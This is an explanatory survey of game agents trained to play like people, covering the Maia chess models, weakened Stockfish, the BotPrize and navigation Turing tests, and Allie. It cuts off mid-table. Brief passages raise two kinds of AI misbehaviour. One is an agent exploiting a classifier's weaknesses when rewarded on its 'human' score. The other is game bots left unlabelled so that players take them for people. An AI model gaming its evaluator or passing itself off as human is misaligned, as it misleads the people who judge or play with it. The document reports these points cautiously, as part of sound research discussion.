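# Human-likeness and competence in game agents trained to imitate human play

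## What it means to imitate human play

Human-like game agents are programs that play a game the way people play it, mistakes included. Most work on game-playing programs has aimed at winning instead. In chess, Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in 1997, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) dates definitively superhuman play to 2005. The number of people playing chess kept growing, but chess programs became less fun to play against and less instructive. Researchers have since trained programs on records of human games to play more like people in chess, Go, the negotiation game Diplomacy, cooperative games and video games.

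### One position, three programs

Suppose both players open a chess game by pushing the king's pawn two squares, and White then moves the queen to the side of the board (1.e4 e5 2.Qh5), where it attacks Black's pawn on e5. A good reply is to guard the pawn by moving a knight to c6. Pushing the g-pawn one square (2...g6) is a terrible reply, because the queen takes the pawn on e5 with check and takes the rook in the corner on the next move. The push looks natural, though, because it attacks the queen.

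According to Lichess' *King's Pawn Game*, which uses the free chess site's own statistics, players rated 1000 to 2500 choose the knight move 49% of the time and the pawn push 4% of the time, and White wins 79% of the games in which Black pushes the pawn. Weak players choose the push far more often. Chessiverse's *Wayward Queen Attack*, which also uses Lichess data, reports that players rated about 400 choose the push 13.9% of the time and the knight move only 30.3%, while players rated 2500 choose the knight move 84.5% of the time. On Chess.com, another chess site, players rated under 600 have blundered more than 63 million rooks this way, according to CoachJKane's *Is Scholars Mate The Best Beginner Opening?*.

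Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines in the world, is designed to win. It calculates a few moves ahead, finds that the pawn push loses a rook, and plays the knight move or another move about as good.

An engine like that is no use as an opponent for a beginner, so its developers let users weaken it. Stockfish has a Skill Level setting from 0 to 20. At lower levels, according to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the engine plays a weaker move with a certain probability. Against the early queen it will mostly reply well and now and then reply badly, but the setting doesn't account for which bad replies tempt people. The results can look odd. In a forum thread, *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, a user posted a game in which a weakened Stockfish could have checkmated in one move with a rook but moved the rook elsewhere, apparently at random. The user pointed out that a short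 search could not be the reason, since even a very short search finds a mate in one.

Beginners miss mates in one too, so a single game is weak evidence. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ran a larger test in which they weakened Stockfish differently, by limiting how far ahead it looks. Their 15 versions chose the same move as the human player in 33 to 41% of positions, and every version matched strong players more often than weak ones. If limiting the search made the engine play like a weak person, the most limited versions should have matched weak players best. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* describes the outcome as "regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in".

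A program can also be designed only to predict what a person of a given rating would play in a given position. The Maia chess engines, discussed below, work this way. For players rated 400, a perfect predictor would assign a probability of about 30% to the knight move and about 14% to the pawn push. If it then picked its moves in those proportions, it would lose the rook in about one game in seven, as those players do. If it always played the most likely move, it would play the knight move at both 400 and 2500, and would be indistinguishable from Stockfish in this position.

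### Policies, training, search and ratings

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given situation, usually by giving each possible action a probability. The percentages for players rated 400 are the row of a policy for one position. A full policy needs a row for every position that could arise. Most positions in real games occur only once, so nobody can fill in such a table by counting moves. Instead, a neural network computes each row from the position.

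Imitation learning means training an agent on records of what people did. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the network receives a recorded position and assigns probabilities to the possible moves, and training adjusts the network to make the move the person played slightly more probable. Formally, training minimises the average of −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy π gives to the recorded action a in the situation s. If the records come from beginners and some contain a bad pawn push, the network learns to give that move some probability, since nothing in the training procedure marks it as bad.

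Self-play uses no human examples. The agent plays against copies of itself, and training reinforces whatever wins. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, starting from the rules, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program trained the same way. At first such an agent moves at random, so it is as likely to push the g-pawn as to make any other move. Sometimes its copy then takes the rook and wins, so over many games the push becomes rare. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games are enough to take Leela from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000.

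Tree search means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. In the basic version, described in the Stockfish project's FAQ, the program tries its own moves, then the opponent's replies, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the best reply. Programmers count depth in half-moves, one for each move by either side. The pawn push looks fine at depth one, but at depth two Black has lost a pawn, and at depth four the rook. A complete search grows quickly with depth, because there are 20 possible first moves and usually more later. Even an engine that scores millions of positions a second would get no further than a depth of about eight or ten. Real engines therefore discard most branches early. At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average.

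An Elo rating estimates a player's strength from game results. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) reports that some human players on Lichess are 2600 points apart.

Ratings from different groups of players are not comparable, because each group's scale has its own fixed reference point. Stockfish can be weakened to aim for a chosen Elo rating between 1320 and 3190, but its developers tied that scale to a rating list for engines. Stockfish set to 1500 may therefore play very differently from a person rated 1500 on Lichess.

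### Playing well and playing like a person

Wins, points or a rating measure an agent's competence. Measuring its human-likeness requires comparing its choices with recorded human choices, or having people who watch or play against it judge how human it seems. For a chess position, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg distinguish the question "What move should be played?" from "What move will a human play?" They add that matching people's overall performance does not answer the second question. Two players can win equally often and still make different choices in nearly every hard decision.

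The same neural network design can learn to play strongly or to imitate people, depending on whose moves it is trained to predict. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained one design in both ways. Trained on engine self-play, it added over 100 Elo points to Leela, and some configurations went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. Trained on human games from Lichess, it predicted people's moves better than any earlier model.

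How much human-likeness and competence conflict depends on whom the agent copies. An agent that copies players rated 2500 answers the early queen with the good knight move about 84% of the time, and copying these players more faithfully also makes it stronger. Much research on imitation learning has concerned tasks where people still outperform machines. In those tasks, too, a more faithful copy performs better, so researchers rarely had to choose between the two goals.

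When a program imitates beginners, playing well and playing like a human become separate goals. A chess program that never loses a rook plays better than someone rated 400 but is a less accurate imitation of them. Strong play can also differ from human play without being especially deep. In *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) describe a match in a tactical war game in which a program had two soldiers left against one. One of the two was aiming at the enemy, but its comrade stood in the way. The program fired anyway, killed both and won. People rarely do this because they avoid harming their own side, even when the rules don't penalize it.

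Observers can also misjudge whether a player is human because of how well or badly it plays. Świechowski and Ślęzak expect both extremely weak and extremely strong agents to seem not human. In shooting games, judges associate pixel-perfect aim with bots, and players may suspect a program of cheating when it has only estimated the odds well. These observations concern programs, but the same cues would presumably lead a judge to mistake a person with exceptional aim for a machine.

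Many commentators thought that AlphaZero and Leela played in a human style. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared eight versions of Leela with records of human games, the best matched 46% of moves, more than any version of Stockfish, so the commentators' impression had some basis. But no version matched players of one skill level much better than players of another, and someone looking for a human-like opponent of their own strength would need one that did.

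It is easy to slide between three different claims here:

- An agent chooses human actions if its moves match those that people make in the same situations. Records of play can test this, provided someone has said which people. A professional, an amateur and a child who has just started all play differently.
- An agent seems human if observers take it for a person. Researchers test this with bot Turing tests, in which judges say whether a player is a person or a program. Judges may react to speed, aim or conversation as much as to the choice of action.
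- An agent is presented as human if someone gives players to believe that it is a person. This depends on names, labels and announcements, and the agent's play has no bearing on it.

Any of these can hold without the others. The Maia programs on Lichess choose human moves, but they play under the names maia1, maia5 and maia9, and nobody presents them as people. Conversely, a company could give crude bots ordinary human usernames. A convincing agent also need not be capable. *Digital Player* (2025), a proposal for agents that stand in for people in games, lists being hard to recognise as a machine separately from making excellent decisions.

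### Why people want human-like agents

The oldest reason to imitate human play is to give people practice. Chess sites have long offered weakened engines because losing every game to a perfect opponent teaches little. An opponent that makes the same mistakes as people lets learners practise punishing errors they will see again in games against people.

Tang and colleagues observe that comparing a learner's move with a strong engine's move shows how the learner could have done better, but not how they could realistically have found the better move. A model of players at many ratings can show which positions people start to handle correctly as they improve. In about 22% of the positions they tested, their model predicted a poor move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. Those positions are plausible ones for a learner to study next. The Maia Chess website already shows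 learners an engine's evaluation of each move beside an estimate of how likely people are to play it. Ashton Anderson, who leads the project, described to the University of Toronto a further step in which a personal model points out the mistakes it predicts a particular player will make.

Video-game studios want characters that players find believable, which may have little to do with playing well. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025) tried to measure this by having participants rate AI characters in virtual reality by questionnaire. The characters scored above 7.5 for intelligence and overall believability, but 6.16 for emotion and 5.74 for personality. The ratings did not include any measure of winning. Studios could also use human-like agents to test a game by simulating its players, but Świechowski and Ślęzak point out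 that the records needed for training hardly exist before release, when only developers and testers have played. They also suggest that such agents could populate a new online game until enough people join. A studio using them this way might be tempted to leave the bots unlabelled.

Cooperation is another reason to imitate human play. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, which side each takes matters less than whether both expect the same arrangement. Agents that train only with copies of themselves can settle on a habit that works well between them but fails with a human partner. Training on records of human play is one way to teach an agent people's habits.

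Finally, some researchers are more interested in modelling human decisions than in building an agent that plays the game. *Otter* (2026), which presents a chess model that considers the clock and recent moves, lists cheat detection and research on decisions under uncertainty among the uses of predicting human moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess because it offers an enormous record of individual decisions by people whose skill is known. They hoped to apply the method to fields such as medicine, law, hiring and lending, where people and algorithms may share decisions for a long time.

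Several of these uses assume that people find it easier to deal with an agent that acts like a person, but this needs checking. People are hard to predict and may play the same position differently on different days, so it is unclear whether a faithful copy is easier to anticipate than a strong player that always picks the best move. It is also unclear whether familiar behaviour helps a supervisor notice when something has gone wrong, or encourages trust even when the agent departs from what a person would do. If players mistake an agent for a person, it matters whether anyone led them to believe it, what they would have done differently had they known, and who should have told them.

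## Tests in which people judge whether a player is human

The earliest proposal to test whether people can tell a program from a person used chess. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing described an experiment with three men. One plays chess rather badly. Another runs a chess program by hand, following written rules with pencil and paper to work out his moves. The third, also a poor player, sits in a separate room and plays against one of them without knowing which. Turing thought the third man might find it quite difficult to tell, and wrote that he had tried something similar himself.

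*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) counts this as the first of three tests that Turing proposed. In the famous 1950 test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and must tell which is which. Turing offered that test as a criterion for thinking, but researchers who adapt it to games usually have a more modest aim. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) treats it as a test of the ability to appear human and does not claim that a bot which passes is intelligent. A bot can appear human by being intelligent, but it may also do so through a simple trick.

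Turing had a good reason to choose poor players, since rules simple enough to work through by hand produce weak chess. If the human player had been a master, the opponent judging him could have distinguished him from the rules by how badly the opponent lost, without considering style. In many later tests the machine is the stronger player, so judges can again tell the two apart by skill.

### The BotPrize

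In 2008, Philip Hingston, a computer scientist in Australia, turned this kind of test into a contest called the BotPrize. Entrants wrote bots for *Unreal Tournament 2004*, a first-person shooter in which players run through an arena and score by shooting one another. A character who dies returns a few seconds later.

In the first contest, each of five judges played ten-minute matches against two opponents, a bot and a human volunteer. The volunteers were moderately skilled computer science students who played to win a small cash prize and had no reason to help the judge. Hingston gave every character the same appearance and a random name such as "player265", and he switched off chat so that judges could identify a bot only by how it played. After each match, the judge rated both opponents on a scale from unconvincing bot to human. Judges could rate both opponents as human, so a bot could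 in principle convince all five judges. Hingston required a bot to convince four of the five to pass.

No bot came close to the pass mark. Two bots fooled two judges each, and another fooled one. Every human volunteer had a higher average rating than every bot, but only three of the five volunteers reached the pass mark. The 2009 contest had similar results. Judges said that bots shot too accurately, got stuck, forgot about opponents and stubbornly repeated themselves. They recognised people by their aggression and by how they adapted. For 2009, Hingston had altered one weapon so that it froze its target to the floor for 30 seconds, and people quickly learned to freeze an opponent and then switch to an ordinary gun.

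Running these matches was laborious, so Hingston moved the judging into the game, where the people playing judged each other as well as the bots. *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) describes a gun, given to every player, with one firing mode for bots and another for people. Hitting a bot in bot mode killed it instantly and earned 10 points, compared with one point for an ordinary kill. A player who chose the wrong mode died and lost 10 points. The gun worked only once on each opponent, so players could not guess, see the result and then exploit it.

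The organisers later softened these rules. By 2011, according to TechRaptor, a shot from the judging gun did no harm and only attached the label "BOT" or "HUMAN" to the opponent. A player could reverse the label by firing in the other mode. A player's humanness rating was the share of these judgements that were "human", and a bot needed more than 50% to win the grand prize.

### The two winners of 2012

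Two bots passed that mark in 2012. In *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report ratings of 52.2% for MirrorBot, 51.9% for their own UT^2, 36.0% for the next bot and between 16% and 26.1% for the other three. Human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary*.

MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, copied the person in front of it. Most of the time it ran ordinary code for moving, collecting items and shooting, with some noise added to its path to hide the brief stops that bots make at waypoints. According to *Optimising Humanness*, by Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva, it began mirroring when it met an opponent who wasn't attacking it, probably a human judge observing it. MirrorBot then recorded everything it could see the opponent do, including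 aiming, moving, jumping, crouching, firing and changing weapons. It played the recording back after a delay, 115 milliseconds by default, while facing the opponent and keeping a constant distance. The mirroring lasted about eight seconds. Polceanu described this to TechRaptor as "borrowing" the other player's humanness.

UT^2 is a bot from the University of Texas at Austin. In their 2011 slides, *UT^2*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen reported that it scored about 32% in 2010, compared with about 35% for the bots that come with the game. Judges complained that it fired too soon after seeing someone and stayed locked onto a target while dodging. They associated people with "incredibly poor target tracking", running past an enemy without shooting, and standing around to watch. The team concluded that judges expect opponents of roughly their own skill and that UT^2 was too good.

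The bot chose its actions from a prioritized list of modules, with getting unstuck at the top, fighting further down and observing at the bottom. Its programmers evolved a neural network to control movement in combat. They randomly altered networks over many generations and kept those that dealt the most damage, took the least and bumped into the fewest walls. Schrum told UT Austin News that the bot would have evolved perfect aim if damage had been the only goal. The team therefore made the bot's shots less accurate when it moved quickly or fired from a distance, so it had to evolve good tactics within those limits.

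UT^2 used recordings of people's movements to explore and to free itself when it got stuck. Bots often reveal that they aren't human by getting stuck on a corner or a lift, where ordinary route-planning fails. The team stored paths that people had taken through the same levels, and when UT^2 got stuck, it could find the nearest stored path and follow it. With these paths, it got stuck less often and for less time. The programmers also deliberately made the bot somewhat irrational, because people with a grudge will chase an enemy even when it doesn't help them.

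Neither bot learned its overall policy from records of human play. MirrorBot had no stored human data. UT^2 used human data to get around the level and was otherwise a competent fighter with a handicap.

### What it means to outscore people

Gizmodo objected to the 2012 result, arguing that people should by definition have scored 100%, so judges who gave them 40% had failed to recognise human behaviour, and that a bot cannot be more human than the thing it emulates. Gizmodo is right that a bot cannot be more human than a person, but the rating measures how often judges call a player human, and they can call a bot human more often than they do a person.

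The small share of humans among the players may partly explain the 40%. GamesBeat's *How Unreal Tournament bots passed the Turing test* describes a final with four people, four of the game's own bots and six entrants, so four of the 14 players were human. A judge who knew this and couldn't tell people from bots would do best to call nearly everyone a bot. People would then score badly even if they played naturally. The low human average therefore doesn't show that the people played like machines.

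The bots' lead was also small and rested on little data. UT^2 was rated human in 14 of 27 judgements and MirrorBot in 12 of 23. Either bot would have finished below 50% if one of its "human" verdicts had gone the other way. Even if every judgement were independent, a 95% confidence interval for either rating would run from about a third to about 70%, which includes the human average. Risto Miikkulainen, who built UT^2 with two doctoral students, said the result was "not a fluke", and UT^2 had indeed won a warm-up contest a month earlier. It's reasonable to believe that both bots were much more convincing than those of 2008, but there is much weaker evidence that they were more convincing than people.

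MirrorBot also shows that a bot can seem human without choosing the actions a human would choose. It replayed movements that a person had just made, but that person was facing MirrorBot, and people don't normally respond to a stranger by repeating the stranger's movements an eighth of a second later. A comparison with records of human play would presumably have marked the bot down for this. The judges tended to take it as a sign that the player was human, perhaps because it looked like a social response. Polceanu's paper *MirrorBot* argues that the mirroring itself raised the bot's score. Human players had no comparable technique, and most of them were concentrating on winning.

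### Judging from video

Judges can also watch recordings. Before the BotPrize, John Laird and a colleague showed eight judges videos of people and bots playing the shooter *Quake*. Hingston reports that the judges recognised people in 16 of 18 cases but bots in only 27 of 48, which is barely better than chance. Reaction time and aiming skill seemed to affect how human a bot looked, while aggression did not. These findings are tentative because the data were noisy, but the one about aggression conflicts with the views of the BotPrize judges of 2008 and 2009, who listed aggression as a sign of a human player.

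*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) narrowed the task to walking from one place to another, so that judges could assess only movement. A character lands on a large game map and has to reach one of 16 possible targets. The researchers trained two agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for approaching and reaching the target quickly. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, such as its position and the direction of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image, which the researchers expected to make it move more like a person, since people navigate by sight.

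Sixty Microsoft employees, in two groups of 30, each judged ten pairs of videos, picking the video in each pair that was more likely to show a human player. Six pairs compared a person with an agent, and four compared the two agents. Judges picked the person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic agent. Both agents reliably reached their targets, but this competence did not make them look human.

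When judges saw the two agents side by side, most thought the hybrid one more human, as expected. Yet judges had picked out the person slightly more often against the hybrid agent than against the symbolic one. If human-likeness were a fixed property of each video, the agent that looked more human should have been harder to tell from a person. Judges who had been comparing people with the hybrid agent also chose it over the symbolic one 78% of the time, compared with 62% in the other group. Devlin and colleagues had matched the videos across the groups and suspected that what judges had already seen affected their choices.

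Collecting human verdicts for every new version of an agent is expensive, so the same researchers tried to automate the judging. They trained six classifiers on recordings labelled as human or agent and tested them on players and agents that were new to them. The best two classifiers identified the source of 85% of the recordings, and the worst identified 58%. Most of the human judges had been right about each pair containing a person, so the classifiers' agreement with the majority on those pairs matched their accuracy. When both videos showed agents, every classifier predicted the judges' preferences poorly, and some rankings were the reverse of the human ones.

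This makes such a scorer less useful to a developer trying to improve an agent, who needs to compare two versions and find out which seems more human. The classifiers had learned to separate these particular agents from these particular people, and they could do so using any reliable difference, including ones that no judge would notice. The best two used only the character's coordinates, not the image. Devlin and colleagues also advise against rewarding an agent for a high score, since the agent could learn to exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

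### An agent built to pass

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) modified the hybrid agent to fix what looked wrong in its videos. It swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved unusually slowly. They changed the reward to include a small penalty for each of these faults and gave the agent finer control over turning, with 14 possible actions instead of eight. They trained it without recordings of people. The new agent reached the target in about 12 seconds, as the old ones did, so a difference in how human the agents were judged to be could not come from a difference in skill.

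The judges this time were paid workers recruited online, 50 for each of the old agents and 92 for the new one. Each judge watched six pairs of videos, and each pair showed one person and one agent. The median judge picked the person in 83% of pairs against both old agents and in 50% against the new agent. Milani and colleagues had decided beforehand that an agent would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the median included 50%, and only the new agent passed.

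The criterion is clearer than most, but a median over six pairs is a coarse measure. It can hide judges who did well if others did equally badly, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. When the researchers repeated the analysis with samples of 50 judges, to match the other groups, the interval averaged 44% to 63%. Still, the contrast with the old agents is large, and it came from fixing three visible faults.

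The judges also explained their choices, and two researchers sorted 395 of these explanations by the features mentioned. Smoothness of movement came up most, along with how purposeful the character seemed and whether it responded to its surroundings. Judges tended to associate all of these with people. Those who picked the person in more than 80% of pairs mentioned smoothness about as often as less accurate judges did, but they tended to cite smooth movement as a sign of a human. The less accurate judges more often cited it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they wrongly expected an AI to move perfectly.

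Judges' experience with games made no measurable difference to their accuracy, and their confidence was not much of a guide to it. They were most confident when comparing people with the hybrid agent, and they were usually right. But they were about as confident with the new agent, which they did not usually identify, as with the symbolic agent, which they usually did.

The judges interpreted the test question in different ways. Milani and colleagues asked them in which video the character navigated "more like a human would in the real world", because the researchers wanted to make characters believable rather than convince players that a person was controlling them. One judge objected that a real person who jumped down as far as the character in one video would almost certainly be badly hurt. Another took a bump against a wall as a sign that the player had looked away from the screen for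 a moment. Of the 53 answers that the researchers checked for this difference, two clearly concerned real-world walking, 11 concerned people playing a video game, and 40 could have meant either. An agent could easily pass under one interpretation and fail under the other. For example, a character that strafes (steps sideways while facing forward) moves as if a gamer were controlling it, but not like a pedestrian.

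### A Turing test in chess

Chess removes some of these ambiguities, because the board shows nothing but moves. Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, had 24 players each play eight games and say after each one whether the opponent was a person or an engine. They faced four opponents twice each:

- a person rated 1136 on Lichess's scale for fast games;
- Maia1, an engine that predicts the moves of players rated around 1100;
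- Stockfish weakened to skill level 4 of 20;
- Stockfish at full strength.

Each game began at move 10 from a different balanced position, and each side had five minutes. An experimenter entered the opponent's moves and took 10 seconds over each. Participants had said before the experiment that they would look for quick replies in complicated positions as a sign of an engine, and the fixed delay removed that cue. They knew their main task was to identify the opponent, and that people and engines might not appear in equal numbers. They thought aloud as they played. Each participant met the opponents in a different order, which balanced out any effect of practice.

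| Opponent | Playing strength | Judged human, of 48 games | Judged an engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Below most participants | 34 | 14 |
| Maia | Below most participants | 33 | 15 |
| Weakened Stockfish | Slightly above the participants | 18 | 30 |
| Full-strength Stockfish | Above any human | 12 | 36 |

Maia passed for human almost exactly as often as the human player did. Weakened Stockfish passed much less often, and participants used words such as "strange" and "weird" more often in its games than in any others. This is consistent with Stockfish's skill setting not being based on the mistakes people make.

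However, the opponents differed in strength. The participants, whose average rating was 1564, usually beat the person and Maia, tended to lose to weakened Stockfish and almost always lost to the full version. Someone who ignored style and called every opponent that beat them an engine would have produced similar results. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repeating the test with players and engines of comparable rating. Until someone does, the gap between Maia and weakened Stockfish is only suggestive evidence that imitating human mistakes makes an engine seem more human than inserting weak moves does.

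The objection doesn't apply to the comparison between Maia and the person, because the two were about equally strong. But with 48 games each, the experiment could have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points. It shows that Maia is hard to tell apart from one weak player in a short game with no timing information.

Across all 192 games in the table, the judges answered "human" 97 times, or almost exactly half, although three in four opponents were engines. They were right in 115 games (60%), fewer than the 75% they would have got right by always answering "engine". The judges seem to have expected roughly equal numbers of humans and engines despite the warning, and that expectation alone would have raised every engine's score.

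Stronger players were somewhat more likely to recognise full-strength Stockfish as an engine, and somewhat more likely to take Maia for a person. The correlation between a player's rating and calling Maia human was 0.38, which is not statistically significant with 24 participants. Eisma and colleagues suggest that strong players are better at recognising human-like moves but didn't realise that an engine could produce them. Alternatively, stronger players may have inferred that Maia was human because they found it easier to beat, and they did rate it as weaker. But they also rated the human opponent as weaker, and the correlation between a player's rating and calling that opponent human was slightly negative, at −0.12. Neither explanation accounts for this, and with so few players the whole pattern may be chance. The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that Maia fooled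 stronger players in particular.

### What the verdicts depend on

A verdict in one of these tests depends on the player's behaviour and on what the judge thinks people and machines are like. In their comments, some of the chess players took missed checkmates by weakened Stockfish as proof of an engine, while others took them as proof of a person, since a computer would surely have seen them. Participants who mistook the person for an engine often cited simple mistakes, which they attributed to a low-level program. Eisma and colleagues compare this with an experiment on self-driving cars, in which some observers thought that only a human would brake so hard and others thought that the sensors must have detected the obstacle late. If the public learns that programs can make human mistakes, the same moves may no longer convince judges that the player is human.

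The judge's viewpoint matters too. A judge who plays in the match can set traps, and Schrum and colleagues noted that BotPrize judges did so, for instance by trying to get an opponent to follow them. Someone watching a video can't do this, though they can pause and rewind. On the other hand, Milani and colleagues point to earlier work in which players who had to judge during a game neglected either the judging or the game. In 2014 the BotPrize combined the two viewpoints, giving equal weight to the players in the match and to spectators recruited online:

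H = 0.5 × (rating by players in the match) + 0.5 × (rating by spectators)

MirrorBot won again, but Mora and colleagues report that it fell short of the 0.5 needed to pass. TechRaptor reports that it scored only three percentage points below the best human player, so people must have found the new test hard too. Mirroring probably suffers under this formula, because the player being copied may experience a friendly exchange while a spectator sees two characters making the same movements. The combined score doesn't show whether that happened, but Mora and colleagues observed that MirrorBot sometimes just moved around a rival, waiting for it to act, when a person would have reacted.

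The effect of exposure length is harder to isolate, because no game study here varied it on purpose. Milani and colleagues' videos averaged 8.3 seconds for the symbolic agent and 15.3 seconds for the hybrid agent, and they suspect that this is why judges felt less sure about the symbolic one. MirrorBot also kept up its imitation for about eight seconds, so a judge who watched for longer might have noticed it repeating the behavior. Chat studies offer a rough comparison. Temtsin and colleagues removed the usual five-minute limit, and all but one of their interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo, although a related model had reportedly passed an earlier five-minute test. Their interrogators could also compare the model with a real person, so the extra time may not fully explain the result.

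## Chess engines trained to predict human moves

Game records let researchers test human-likeness without relying on a judge's expectations of how people or machines play. In chess, the usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the percentage of positions from games between people in which the move a model predicts as most likely is the one the person played.

### The original Maia

In 2020 McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained neural networks with AlphaZero's design on human games instead of self-play. They sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, each 100 points wide, the lowest starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. They kept only games in which both players were in the same band, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band. They named the set of nine networks Maia.

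Each network receives the current position and the 12 half-moves that led to it, and gives every possible move a probability. Maia predicts the most likely legal move, without tree search. Adding even a small search of ten continuations lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search favours moves that turn out well, but people often make mistakes.

The researchers left out of the test games at the fastest time limits, where players often care more about the clock than about good moves. They also dropped the first ten half-moves of each game, because many players have memorised their openings, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left, who may be moving almost at random. The score therefore mostly reflects moves that players had some time to think about, in positions they had not prepared.

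On this test the Maia networks scored between 46% and 53%, compared with between 33% and 41% for the weakened versions of Stockfish and at most 46% for Leela. Unlike those engines, each Maia network also did best on players close to its own band. The 1100 network peaked at 50.8% on players rated in the 1200s, and the 1900 network peaked at 52.9% on players in its own band.

Still, the networks for players rated 1100 and 1900 predicted the same move in 65% of positions, so a lot of what they learned applies to players at all these levels. Maia's predictions were most accurate where one move was clearly better than the rest, and such moves are often obvious, like recapturing a piece. It was worse at predicting blunders, though better than Leela at those too.

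### One model for every rating

Because the nine networks were trained separately, their predictions are not very consistent across skill levels. Tang and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which the player can checkmate in one move. The Maia network for players rated 1100 found the mate, but the one for players rated 1700 missed it. A learner couldn't use these predictions to work out at what level people start to solve the puzzle.

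Their own model, Maia-2, is a single network that receives the ratings of both players. It first computes a set of features from the position, without regard to who is playing. An attention step, which decides how much weight each feature gets, then brings in the ratings:

Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W

Here Q holds the "queries", which determine the weights, e_a and e_o are lists of numbers the network has learned for the rating ranges of the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins the two lists end to end, and W is a learned matrix. The network can thus emphasise different features of a position depending on whether it is predicting a beginner's move or an expert's.

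In the mate puzzle, the probability that Maia-2 gives to the right move rises steadily from 22% at a rating of 1100 to 45% at 1900. Tang and colleagues found that in 27% of the positions they sampled, Maia-2's probability for the best move never fell as the rating rose, compared with 1% for the original Maia. Changing the player's rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

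Maia-2 predicted human moves only slightly more accurately than Maia. Its accuracy averaged 53.25% over three groups of players, almost two points more than the best single Maia network. But Maia has different networks for different players. Tang and colleagues tested three of them, and using the most accurate one for each group gives an average of 52.4%, 0.8 points below Maia-2. Maia-2's main advantage is that its predictions are consistent across ratings.

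Tang and colleagues also removed the earlier moves from the input, judging that they had little effect on human choices. In theory, a chess player needs to know only the current position, and a model that uses only the position trains faster and works on puzzles that don't come from a game. However, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that including earlier moves added three points, and later models included them again.

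### The game as a sequence of moves

In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Allie to predict the next chess move from all the moves before it, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. Allie's vocabulary is the 1,968 possible moves, each written as a starting square and a destination, plus special entries such as one for resigning. Each game's sequence begins with the two players' ratings and the time limit. The researchers started from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained Allie on 91 million fast ("blitz") games from 2022.

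Allie is given the moves of a game but not the board position, so it has to infer where the pieces are. It learned to do this well. Its top choice was legal in almost every position from human games, and in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves, which are very different from its training data.

Allie has three outputs: a probability for each next move, the number of seconds a person would think, and an estimate of who will win. For each move in a game, training reduces the sum

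−log p(m) + (t̂ − t)² + (v̂ − v)²

where p(m) is the probability that Allie gave to the move m that the person played, t̂ and t are the predicted and actual thinking times, and v̂ and v are the predicted and actual results of the game.

The correlation between predicted and actual thinking time was 0.697, so the predictions account for about half of the variation. Allie tends to predict less time than people take. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because people play most blitz moves in under five seconds, so short guesses are usually close.

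Allie resigns if it rates resigning as more likely than any legal move and also predicts that it will lose. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player resigned and in 0.1% of those where the player continued. Even that 0.1% matters, because people play on in far more positions than they resign in. If people resigned in one position out of 100, roughly one in ten of Allie's resignations would come where a person had continued. This is still a good result, given that earlier chess models didn't attempt to predict resignations.

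Allie's estimate of who will win also differs from an engine's evaluation, because Allie learned it from the results of human games. In one opening position, Stockfish gave Black a 77% chance of winning, while Allie gave White a 79% chance. Black's advantage depended on a series of precise moves. The person playing Black didn't find them and lost within five moves.

### Squares and earlier positions

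Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, returns to using board positions as input. Its design, Chessformer, represents a position as 64 units, one per square. Each unit encodes the square's contents in the current position and the previous seven. Attention lets information pass between any two squares.

An ordinary attention step does not include information about which squares are neighbours, so designers have to supply it. Distance is a poor guide to which squares matter to each other in chess, because a bishop can move between opposite corners of the board in one turn if nothing is in the way. In text, by contrast, words that are close together usually matter more to each other. Chessformer therefore uses the whole position to compute a number for each pair of squares, which raises or lowers the attention between them. In one part of a network with this design, these numbers corresponded to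 the moves of many kinds of pieces early in the game and mostly to king moves near the end. A small version of Maia-3 reached 55.4% accuracy with this technique, compared with 54.7% with a fixed learned label for each square.

Zhang and colleagues built a test set on which these models can be compared. It contains 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, excluding the first five moves by each side and any moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

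| Model | Form of the input | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest of the nine networks | Board | 92 million in all | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Board and both ratings | 23 million | 52.0% |
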